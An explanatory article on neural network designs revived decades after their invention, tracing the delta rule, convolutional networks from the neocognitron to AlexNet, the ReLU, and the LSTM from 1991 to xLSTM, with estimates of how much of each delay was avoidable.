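# Neural network architectures revived decades after their invention

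## What it means for a network design to be revived

Several neural network designs central to artificial intelligence are decades older than the systems that use them. Widrow and Hoff (1960) introduced one of these, the delta rule, in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* as a way to correct a small electrical machine using its own errors. A descendant of the rule is now used in 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter language model that Kimi (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced in July.

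A design counts as revived when it returns to wide use, or to leading results, after years in which few people used it. Signal engineers never stopped using the delta rule to tune filters, so only its role inside neural networks counts as revived.

### Weights, errors and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are right.

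Widrow and Hoff's machine, Adaline, was about the size of a lunch pail and had a single unit. An operator entered a pattern on a four-by-four grid of switches, each worth +1 or −1, and the machine computed a weighted sum. It had 17 weights, one for each switch and one for a constant input, and each was set by a knob. To teach Adaline a pattern, the operator read the error off a meter and turned every knob far enough to remove one seventeenth of it, then moved on to the next pattern. Training usually took ten to twenty patterns.

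A single unit can compute only a narrow class of functions, and that class shrinks to a vanishing share of all the possible ones as the inputs multiply. Networks with several layers escape the limit but are harder to train. A weight in the middle affects the output only through everything that comes after it, and no meter shows how far to turn it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, popularized the solution that researchers still use. They defined the total error as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs $y$ and the desired outputs $d$:

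$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum (y-d)^2$$

In backpropagation, a forward pass computes the output of every unit, layer by layer. A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to find the slope $\partial E/\partial w$ for each weight $w$, which is how much the error $E$ would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step downhill, $\Delta w=-\varepsilon\,\partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, and the process repeats. One of the 1986 networks learned to detect whether a row of six on-off values was symmetrical about its center, which no network without an intermediate layer can do. It needed two intermediate units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs.

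### Convolution, recurrence and attention

Networks differ in how they combine inputs from different places in an image or a text. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. Weights that respond to a vertical edge in one corner therefore respond to one anywhere in the image, and the network needs far fewer weights than if each position had its own.

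A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory, its state, from each step to the next. The new state depends on the old state and the current item, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},x_t)$. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that backpropagation also works for recurrent networks, because a recurrent network that runs for three steps is equivalent to a three-layer network whose layers share the same weights. Recurrent networks are slow, however, because step 1,000 cannot begin until step 999 has finished, no matter how many processors are free.

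Attention compares the items directly. From each item the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value, and the match between one item's query and another item's key determines how much of the other item's value enters the result. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

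Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Earlier systems had nearly always attached attention to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and called the resulting design the transformer. Most language models since then have used it.

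A transformer layer can process all the positions of a training text at once, but the work grows with the square of the text's length. For $n$ items of $d$ numbers each, an attention layer takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer $nd^2$, so attention needs fewer operations for a sentence but far more for a book. This is one reason for the renewed interest in older designs with a fixed-size memory. Full attention, the transformer's standard operation, compares each item with every earlier one, while linear attention compresses the past into a fixed-size memory. Kimi K3 is a hybrid model. Its delta-rule layers use linear attention, and its other 24 layers, according to Kimi's model card, attend to earlier items directly.

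### Architecture, training recipe and compute

A network's architecture is the fixed plan of which operations it applies and how they connect, as opposed to the weights it learns. The smaller of the 2017 transformers, for example, had twelve layers, vectors of 512 numbers and eight attention operations side by side. The training recipe is everything about training except the architecture, including the optimizer (the procedure that uses slopes to change the weights), the learning rate, the length of training, data augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples) and regularization (discouraging the network from merely memorizing its examples). Vaswani and colleagues trained that transformer for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose for the first 4,000 and then fell.

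A new model usually changes both architecture and training recipe, so one cannot tell from its score which change helped. Kimi credits K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, but attributes the gain to structural changes and better training and data recipes together. Nine months earlier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had made a cleaner comparison in *Kimi Linear*. They trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid with delta-rule layers and a full-attention counterpart on an identical recipe, and the hybrid did better on every task they tried. A shared recipe may still suit one design more than another, but it keeps researchers from crediting an architecture with the benefits of better training.

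Researchers measure training computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two FLOPs, so a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs uses about two million FLOPs to process each item in a forward pass. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger transformer took $2.3\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. It scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, a group of convolutional networks, had scored 26.36 after $7.7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs of training.

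Those amounts are now tiny. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 language model, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, roughly 20 million times the 2017 figure. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a design that needs a thousand times more compute than anyone has becomes feasible in a little over four years.

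### Three dates

How long a design lay unused depends on which dates one measures between. The relevant dates are when someone first published the design, when it first competed with rival methods on a real task, and when it came into general use.

The measured gap between a design's invention and its revival can vary widely with the start and end dates chosen, as convolutional networks show. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early version in 1979. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, starts from a 1982 paper by Fukushima and Miyake, and notes that Yann LeCun and colleagues paired the design with backpropagation in 1989. By the mid-1990s, banks were processing checks with LeCun's networks, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Convolutional networks came into general use only after 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image-recognition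 contest with 85 percent accuracy, ten percentage points above the previous year's winner. Alexander Wissner-Gross's Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, uses a later end date of 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet came close to human performance at classifying objects.

| Clock starts | Check reading, mid-1990s | AlexNet, 2012 | GoogLeNet, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 1979 | about 16 years | 33 years | 35 years |
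| Fukushima and Miyake, 1982 | about 13 years | 30 years | 32 years |
| Pairing with backpropagation, 1989 | about 6 years | 23 years | 25 years |

The delay was six years or 35, depending on how it is counted. Six years is the time from a trainable convolutional network to a useful one. The 35 years include a decade before anyone had paired the design with backpropagation.

Even the date of first publication can be hard to determine, because it depends on how much of the later design has to be present. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) appears to cite the same 1963 paper instead for an early memory that stores pairs of patterns.

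### Why designs wait

A published design can go unused because there is too little computing power or data, because the design still needs some modification, or because it gets too little attention from researchers.

The kind of computing power matters as well as the amount. Hooker uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Training a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which the general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled badly because all the data had to pass through a narrow channel to memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, turned out to be good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats; a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs. Hardware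 can also hold back newer ideas. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips that now dominate.

A lack of labeled data held back convolutional networks in particular. A document reader that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 weights and AlexNet had 60 million, though their architectures differed little. Training AlexNet took both GPUs and ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's team published in 2009. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) argue that computing power was the bottleneck at first, and that once that eased, labeled datasets allowed neural networks to realize their potential. Wissner-Gross gives data even more weight. Across six celebrated advances, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, the key algorithm was on average about 18 years old and the key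 dataset less than three. This suggests that the availability of data mattered more than new algorithms, but the sample is small and leaves out good datasets that led to nothing.

Linear attention could originally only add to its memory, so stored items began to interfere with one another in long texts. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with a delta-rule correction, which let the network overwrite what it had stored. Using the rule in very large models also required a more efficient computation. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), which traces the lineage, credits Yang and colleagues with achieving this on modern hardware in 2024.

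Researchers' attention is the hardest of the four to measure. Understanding AI's writer left a 2008 Princeton course in artificial intelligence with the impression that neural networks were a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a rival method with more elegant mathematics. Citation researchers use the term "Sleeping Beauties" for papers that go unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attract attention. Van Raan reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that the most neglected of these papers become much less likely to attract attention the longer they go unnoticed. Citations track attention, though, and a paper can collect many of them even if nobody builds what it describes.

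The shortages overlap. Hooker applies the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that an endeavor fails if it lacks any one of several necessary factors. A delay therefore lasts until the last shortage ends, and its full length is a poor guide to whether anyone could have shortened it. A more informative measure is the avoidable delay, the time from when a design could first have been useful with the available data and computers to when researchers adopted it.

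For convolutional networks the two measures may differ greatly. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its GPUs to uses other than graphics, in 2006, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. If success on the scale of AlexNet required both, then at most three of the 33 years from 1979 to 2012 were avoidable. If a smaller image dataset would have been enough, the number of avoidable years is higher.

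By this definition, avoidable delay includes time lost to neglect and time when the chips and data were available but the design lacked a necessary modification. It excludes time spent waiting for chips or data. "Avoidable" does not imply carelessness, since the right modification can take years to find. The starting date is also hard to establish because, as Hooker observes, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

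Long delays before a design is revived seem to be evidence that researchers miss easy gains, even though many able people in companies and universities compete for the large rewards of finding better architectures. If they had already found the easy gains, a design left unused for decades would probably have been neglected for good reason, and a newcomer should not expect to find an easy improvement in an old journal. Yet in these cases the improvement had already been published. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of each delay was avoidable and how much of the revived design is really old.

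## Convolutional networks, from 1979 to 2012

The original papers on convolutional networks show fairly precisely which parts of the design date from 1979 and which ones each later group added. They also show that American banks relied on the design for years while most vision researchers preferred other methods.

### How a convolutional layer works

Take a gray image of 16 by 16 pixels and a filter of 5 by 5 weights. The layer lays the filter over the top left corner, takes the weighted sum of the 25 pixels there, adds a constant called the bias and applies a fixed function $f$. It then moves the filter one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation, and so on, row by row. The filter fits in 12 positions across and 12 down, which gives a 12-by-12 grid of results called a feature map:

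$$y_{i,j}=f\Big(b+\sum_{u=0}^{4}\sum_{v=0}^{4}w_{u,v}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the pixels, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the bias. If the weights match a short vertical stroke, the map has high values wherever the image contains one, and those values move with the stroke.

A fully connected layer with the same 144 outputs has a separate weight for every pair of pixel and output.

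| Layer with 144 outputs | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 144 × (256 + 1) = 37,008 |
| Each output sees one 5-by-5 patch, with its own weights | 144 × (25 + 1) = 3,744 |
| Convolutional: all outputs share one filter | 25 + 1 = 26 |

Sharing weights reduces the number of weights a layer has to learn, but not the amount of arithmetic it does. The convolutional layer still performs 3,600 multiplications per image, as many as the unshared version in the middle row. Convolutional networks therefore need less data and memory than their size suggests, but they still need a lot of computing.

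One filter finds one kind of feature, so a layer has several filters, each with its own map. A pooling step shrinks the maps by replacing each small block, say two by two, with its average or its maximum. After pooling, a small shift in the stroke's position makes little difference. The next layer's filters read the pooled maps and respond to combinations of features. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) give the example of a seven, which has the end of a horizontal line at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical line near the bottom.

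Backpropagation needs one small change to train a layer whose connections share weights. The program computes the slope for every connection as if each had its own weight, then adds up the slopes of the connections that share a weight.

### The neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network with nearly all of this structure. Fukushima worked at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK and had published preliminary reports in 1979, one of them in English. The model followed David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex, in which simple cells respond to a feature in one place and complex cells still respond if the feature moves a little. Fukushima's "S-cells" applied 5-by-5 filters, and all the cells in a map had the same weights. The "C-cells" responded whenever at least one S-cell in a small patch did, which is a form of pooling. The network had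 a 16-by-16 input followed by three such pairs of layers, with 24 maps in each layer.

The neocognitron had no way to learn from its errors. When a pattern appeared, the S-cell with the largest output in each neighborhood strengthened its active connections, and the other cells in its map received the same change. The training used no digit labels. After each of the digits 0 to 4 had been presented 20 times, a different output cell responded to each digit, wherever it appeared and even when it was somewhat distorted. With all ten digits, the method worked only if Fukushima carefully tuned the settings and chose the presentations. He suspected that 24 maps per layer were too few, but the computer did not have enough memory for more.

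### Adding backpropagation

In 1987 Alex Waibel used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to recognize speech sounds. The filter in this "time-delay" network slides only along the time axis. In *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, Schmidhuber (2021) calls Waibel's network the first convolutional design to combine backpropagation with shared weights.

Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs did the same for images two years later. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the US Postal Service supplied 9,298 scans of handwriting from mail sorted in Buffalo, New York, and the group trained its network on 7,291 of them. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports an error rate of 1 percent, which the network reached by declining to classify about 9 percent of the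 digits. LeCun aimed to use as few free parameters as possible without making the network much less powerful, since a network with fewer numbers to learn is more likely to do well on new examples. In a companion article, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), a single network learned the whole task, from the image of a character to its label. Karpathy retrained that network 33 years later and wrote in *Deep Neural Nets* that he knew of no earlier real-world application trained end to end with backpropagation.

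### Reading checks

LeNet-5, the 1998 version, took a 32-by-32 image and had seven layers. It had 345,308 connections but only 60,000 weights, because many connections shared the same weight. Training took two to three days on a 200-megahertz processor. LeCun and colleagues estimated that training the same network in 1989 would have taken several weeks and required more data than existed, so nobody had considered it.

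In 1998, Yann LeCun and his colleagues compared LeNet-5, a convolutional network, with rival methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits that they had assembled from government collections.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | 2.95% |
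| LeNet-1, the 1989 design, with about 2,600 weights | 1.7% |
| Standard support vector machine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted copies of the digits added | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The best one tied with LeNet-5 in accuracy, within a margin of uncertainty of about 0.1 points. The standard version came within half a point of LeNet-5 even though it had no built-in knowledge of images, and shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not have changed its score. A researcher who looked only at accuracy in 1998 therefore had little reason to choose the convolutional network. The main advantage of LeNet-5 was that it needed only about 400,000 multiply-and-add steps per digit, against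 14 million for a standard support vector machine, although a simplified one needed 650,000 and had 1.1 percent error.

Banks considered a check reader worth buying if it could read half of all checks with less than 1 percent errors, leaving the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business checks, LeCun's system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and rejected the other 17 percent. NCR built the system into machines that American banks began using in June 1996, and within two years it was reading millions of checks a day. Understanding AI quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that at one point it handled more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States.

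### Why vision researchers preferred other methods

Researchers who studied photographs were not persuaded by the success of convolutional networks at reading checks. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that, around the time of their own success, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field believed that such a system had to be designed by hand, from a detailed understanding of the task. Usually, an engineer chose which features of the image to measure, and only the final classifier learned from examples.

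They also had practical objections. In the 1980s, networks with many layers had proved very hard to train, and many researchers concluded that learning from random starting weights was too difficult. Gradient descent might also get stuck in a poor solution from which every small step led uphill. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that this did not seem to happen much, but called the reason something of a theoretical mystery. Neural networks also performed poorly when researchers tried them on larger and more complex images. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* recounts that support vector machines and related "kernel" methods rose as neural networks declined.

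Hand-designed features were a defensible choice for the datasets of the time. They supply knowledge that a network cannot learn from a few tens of thousands of labeled pictures. The mistake was to expect them to keep outperforming networks with more data, and LeCun's group had already published evidence against that. LeNet-5 kept improving as its training set grew from 15,000 to 60,000 digits, and the group predicted in its 1998 paper that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as databases grew.

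### GPU code and labeled photographs

Programmers began moving neural networks to graphics chips well before AlexNet. Schmidhuber lists a twentyfold speedup of ordinary networks by Oh and Jung in 2004, a fourfold speedup of shallow convolutional networks by Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006, and a sixtyfold speedup of deep ones by Dan Cireșan in 2011. Cireșan worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. The resulting network, DanNet, won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and cancer detection in tissue images. It misread 0.56 percent of the traffic signs, about half the average human error of 1.16 percent.

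Large collections of labeled photographs took longer. When Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, she planned to have students label the pictures, but her group calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years, with three people checking each image. Her group presented the finished dataset at a 2009 conference, where it was given only a poster. Li then set up an annual contest with 1,000 image categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but hardly improved in the second year, and Li began to wonder whether the collection was too much for most algorithms.

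In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. The network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It trained for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, going through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet missed 15.3 percent, and the runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed features, missed 26.2 percent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network missed 18.2 percent, eight points better than the runner-up.

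The network had 60 million weights, and 1.2 million photographs were too few to keep it from memorizing its examples. To counter this, the team cropped each picture at random and mirrored it. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half during training so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Depth mattered as well, since removing any of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on the stricter test that allows only one guess.

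### The ReLU's forty years

AlexNet also replaced the function $f$. LeNet-5 had used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. When a unit's input is far from zero, the slope is close to zero, so backpropagation barely changes the weights on that unit's inputs. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, which has a slope of one for every positive input. In a test on a four-layer network, the ReLU version reached 25 percent training error in one sixth of the steps that the hyperbolic tangent version needed. The team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

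Fukushima's 1980 paper uses the ReLU in its formula for the S-cells, and Schmidhuber traces the function to an article Fukushima published in 1969. Krizhevsky's team took it from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. It is hard to blame the 41-year gap on hardware or data, since a ReLU is easier to compute than a hyperbolic tangent and needs no extra examples. The only apparent mathematical objection is that its slope is undefined at zero. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues answered that objection for a similar function, the minimum of several inputs, by pointing out that such rare exceptions do not prevent training from converging. At least the last twelve years of the delay therefore seem avoidable.

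The effect of this oversight is less clear. Small networks like LeNet-5 trained in days anyway, and DanNet won its contests without ReLUs. Large networks probably took several times as much compute to train without them, but could still be trained.

### Who did what first

Schmidhuber is a party to the dispute over credit, and his accounts differ. His earlier timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), credits LeCun's group with applying backpropagation to Fukushima's shared-weight layers in 1989. His 2021 account credits Waibel with being the first to combine them. The two accounts are compatible if Waibel came first for sound and LeCun for images. Fukushima's claim to weight sharing is secure, because in his 1980 paper every cell in a map receives the same weight changes.

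The origin of backpropagation is more contested. Schmidhuber credits Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis, while LeCun and colleagues point to control theory in the early 1960s. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they're being written out* (2024) adds Shun'ichi Amari, who proposed a related method in 1967, but accepts that the North American researchers reached their results independently. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* criticizes a survey by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton for omitting Alexey Ivakhnenko, who published learning methods for deep networks with a colleague in 1965.

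Schmidhuber objects that the 2012 AlexNet paper cited neither Fukushima's network nor his ReLU, and that dropout is a variant of a rule Stephen Hanson published in 1990. The 2017 reprint does cite the neocognitron, and it compares AlexNet's layout with Cireșan's networks. Schmidhuber also holds that the only important task left was to speed up known methods with GPUs, while Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's labeled dataset the essential missing ingredient. DanNet's victories support Schmidhuber's view for narrow tasks such as recognizing traffic signs, but they are weaker evidence for classifying photographs into 1,000 categories, where AlexNet overfitted even with ImageNet.

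### How much of the delay was avoidable

Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1998. Its published layer sizes imply about 720 million connections, so training it with 90 passes through 1.2 million images took roughly 190,000 times as much computation as training LeNet-5. Training AlexNet would have taken between 1,000 and 1,600 years on the processor that trained LeNet-5 in two to three days. Even a thousand such machines running perfectly in parallel would have taken more than a year, and the labeled photographs needed for training were not available.

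The avoidable delay came mostly at the end. By 2009 ImageNet existed, and Hinton had told a machine-learning conference to buy Nvidia cards after using them to train a speech network. Yet no team entered a deep network in the first two ImageNet contests. That puts the avoidable delay for photographs at two to three years. For narrower tasks it could be as much as five, counting from the first GPU code for convolutional networks in 2006, though some of that time was needed for the engineering that raised the speedup from fourfold to sixtyfold.

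It is unclear whether anyone could have built a trained digit reader in 1980. Memory alone would not have ruled this out, since Fukushima's simulation had about 29,000 adjustable connection weights, more than ten times as many as LeNet-1. Backpropagation had been described, but few people knew of it before 1986, and the computers of 1980 may have been too slow for the many passes that training takes.

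The wait for labeled data was also partly tied to the neglect. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea way too far, and by her account people then "did not believe in data". Mechanical Turk had been running for about two years when she started. If more researchers had expected large datasets to help, someone might have finished a collection like ImageNet by 2007, and the avoidable delay would then be closer to five years for photographs too.

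## The LSTM, from 1991 to its rise, fall and return

The long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network built around a memory cell that can hold a value for hundreds of steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997. Google's translation service was using it by 2016, but a few years later transformers had displaced it from most work on language. In 2024 a group that included Hochreiter presented a revised version. It differs a great deal from the 1997 LSTM, whereas the basic plan of convolutional networks hardly changed between 1989 and 2012.

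### The vanishing gradient

In a recurrent network, backpropagation passes the error signal back from the last time step to the first. Take a single unit whose state is $h_t=f(a_t)$, with $a_t=w\,h_{t-1}+u\,x_t$. Each step back multiplies the signal by the weight $w$ and by the slope of $f$, so over $q$ steps the factors form a product:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-q}}=\prod_{k=0}^{q-1} w\,f'(a_{t-k})$$

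If every factor is 0.9, only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of the signal is left after 100 steps. This is called the vanishing gradient. The signal from recent inputs is still strong, so the network learns from those and learns almost nothing from distant ones. If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

Hochreiter (1991) worked out how severe the problem was in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a German diploma thesis that Schmidhuber supervised in Munich. Networks of the time mostly used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 0.25. Hochreiter observed that the units' outputs usually stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the slope averages 0.22. He began training with weights that averaged 0.1 in size. A single path back through such a network keeps 2.2 percent of the signal at each step, which leaves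 about $3\times10^{-17}$ of it after ten steps.

Raising the learning rate or using larger weights doesn't solve the vanishing gradient problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) that a higher learning rate magnifies recent and distant signals by the same factor. Larger weights push the units onto the flat parts of the activation curve, where the slope shrinks faster than the weight grows.

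### The memory unit of 1991

The thesis explored two remedies. One was to shorten the sequence by having a first network learn to predict the next input, so that a second network receives only the inputs that the first failed to predict. This works only if much of the sequence is predictable. The other was a unit for which the factor $w\,f'(a)$ equals one at every step. That requires $f$ to be a straight line, and the simplest choice is $f(x)=x$ with a fixed weight of 1.0 from the unit to itself. Such a unit keeps its value and adds each new input to it.

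Hochreiter tested the unit on sequences that began with one of two symbols and continued with 100 random distractors. At the end, the network had to report which symbol came first. It succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, each time within 4,600 training sequences, though extra inputs that encoded the position in the sequence helped it.

A unit that adds up everything it receives soon fills with irrelevant inputs. It also disturbs the rest of the network when its contents aren't needed. Hochreiter's thesis therefore proposed one unit to scale what enters the memory and another to scale what leaves it. These units are recognizable as the LSTM's input and output gates, but he did not test the complete module.

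The first report on the LSTM is from 1995, four years after Hochreiter's 1991 work. Slow computers do not seem to explain the gap. Some of Hochreiter's runs took up to a week on a Sun workstation, which ruled out broad comparisons, but the network in his 100-step test had 103 inputs and 103 outputs, about as many as the 101 of each in a very similar test in the 1997 LSTM paper. He could probably have tried the LSTM's gates in 1991.

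### How the LSTM cell works

The version now in general use has three gates. In the notation of Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, in *xLSTM* (2024), a cell computes the following at each step $t$:

$$z_t=\tanh(w_z^{\top}x_t+r_z h_{t-1}+b_z)$$
$$i_t=\sigma(w_i^{\top}x_t+r_i h_{t-1}+b_i)$$
$$f_t=\sigma(w_f^{\top}x_t+r_f h_{t-1}+b_f)$$
$$o_t=\sigma(w_o^{\top}x_t+r_o h_{t-1}+b_o)$$
$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,z_t$$
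$$h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the cell's previous output, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The candidate $z_t$ is what the cell might store. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory $c_t$, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory is passed to the rest of the network. The network learns the weights $w$, $r$ and $b$, and so learns when to open each gate.

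To predict "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", an LSTM can use a cell to store the number of the subject. The cell opens its input gate at "keys" and stores a value that marks the plural. It then keeps the input gate shut and the forget gate near one while the network reads "cabinet", and opens the output gate when the verb comes next. Researchers have since found individual cells in trained LSTMs that track grammatical number.

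The error signal survives because of the fifth equation. An ordinary recurrent network recomputes its whole state at every step, and each recomputation multiplies the signal by a weight and a slope. The LSTM adds to its state instead. Along the path from one memory value to the next, the only factor is the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}}=f_t$$

The 1997 cell had no forget gate, so this factor was always one and an error could travel back 1,000 steps undiminished. The error could also travel back through $h_{t-1}$ and the gates, where it could still shrink or grow. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cut off those routes during training, and found no significant difference in the few experiments in which they left them in.

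### The tests of 1997

*LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, a conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, appeared a year before the fuller 1997 version, which used only artificial data. In one test, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. An ordinary recurrent network managed a delay of 4 steps in 78 percent of runs at its best learning rate, but never managed 10 steps, even after five million sequences. The LSTM managed 100 steps in every run, after about 5,000 sequences. The two-network method from 1991 solved the 100-step version in a third of runs, but failed when random symbols filled the middle of the sequence. The LSTM's hardest test of this kind had delays of at least 1,000 steps.

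Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had also found that many tests in earlier papers were too easy. Repeatedly choosing all the weights at random until the network worked solved them faster than the methods those papers proposed. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed their own tasks to rule this out.

"Long Short-Term Memory" (1997) also described the LSTM's limitations. The network struggled when the answer depended on two distant inputs and knowing only one of them didn't help, and it could not tell whether a signal had occurred 99 or 100 steps ago. The paper left speech, music and time series prediction for future work. It gave good evidence that the design solved a real mathematical problem, but none that it was useful in practice.

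### The forget gate

Because the 1997 cell could only add to its memory, the experimenters reset it to zero before each new sequence. A continuous stream, such as speech or a long text, has no marked points for a reset, and without resets the stored value can grow until the cell stops working. In *Learning to Forget* (2000), Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate $f_t$ so that the cell could learn when to clear itself. They converted standard tests into endless streams. The 1997 LSTM and the other methods they tried failed on these, but the LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

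The forget gate removed the LSTM's defining property, a guarantee that its memory cell would preserve a signal over time. The network had to learn to preserve it instead. If the gate stays at 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original strength after 100 steps; at 0.999, about 90 percent remains.

The forget gate is now standard, and the Wikipedia article *Long short-term memory* lists it as part of the common LSTM unit. It may be the most important gate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* reports that a network with only this gate reached 99 percent accuracy on the MNIST digits, against 98.5 percent for a standard LSTM. A 2015 study by Klaus Greff and colleagues had found that the forget gate was one of the two most critical parts of the cell, along with the function that squashes the memory before output. The smaller network also used special starting values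 for its biases, however, which may explain some of its advantage.

The forget gate did not require better hardware or more data, since it adds a fourth set of weights to the existing three and needs no extra examples. Hochreiter had noted the underlying problem in 1991, writing that the memory unit needed marked ends of sequences because its value would otherwise grow too large. The nine-year delay between that remark and the remedy looks avoidable. Its effect is harder to judge, because LSTMs won nothing of note for another nine years after the gate was available.

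### From handwriting to translation

The first prominent successes came in 2009, when LSTM networks by Alex Graves and Schmidhuber won contests in reading connected handwriting. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton set a record on a standard speech-recognition test with several stacked LSTM layers. A year later Ilya Sutskever and colleagues used one LSTM to compress a sentence into a list of numbers and a second to write out the translation. Google put an LSTM system into its translation service in 2016, and the online history *LSTM* puts the service's audience at 500 million people. That page also describes the 1997 paper as buried for 17 years, which is an exaggeration given the 1996 conference paper and the 2009 contests, but general use did come only with translation.

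The transformer ended this period in 2017. Beck and colleagues name three weaknesses that opened the way for it:

- An LSTM has trouble revising what it has stored. In one of their tests, a network scans a sequence for the item most similar to a given one and must report the value attached to it. The LSTM often failed to replace a stored value when a better match came along.
- Each cell holds a single number, and the network does worse at predicting rare words, which take more storage.
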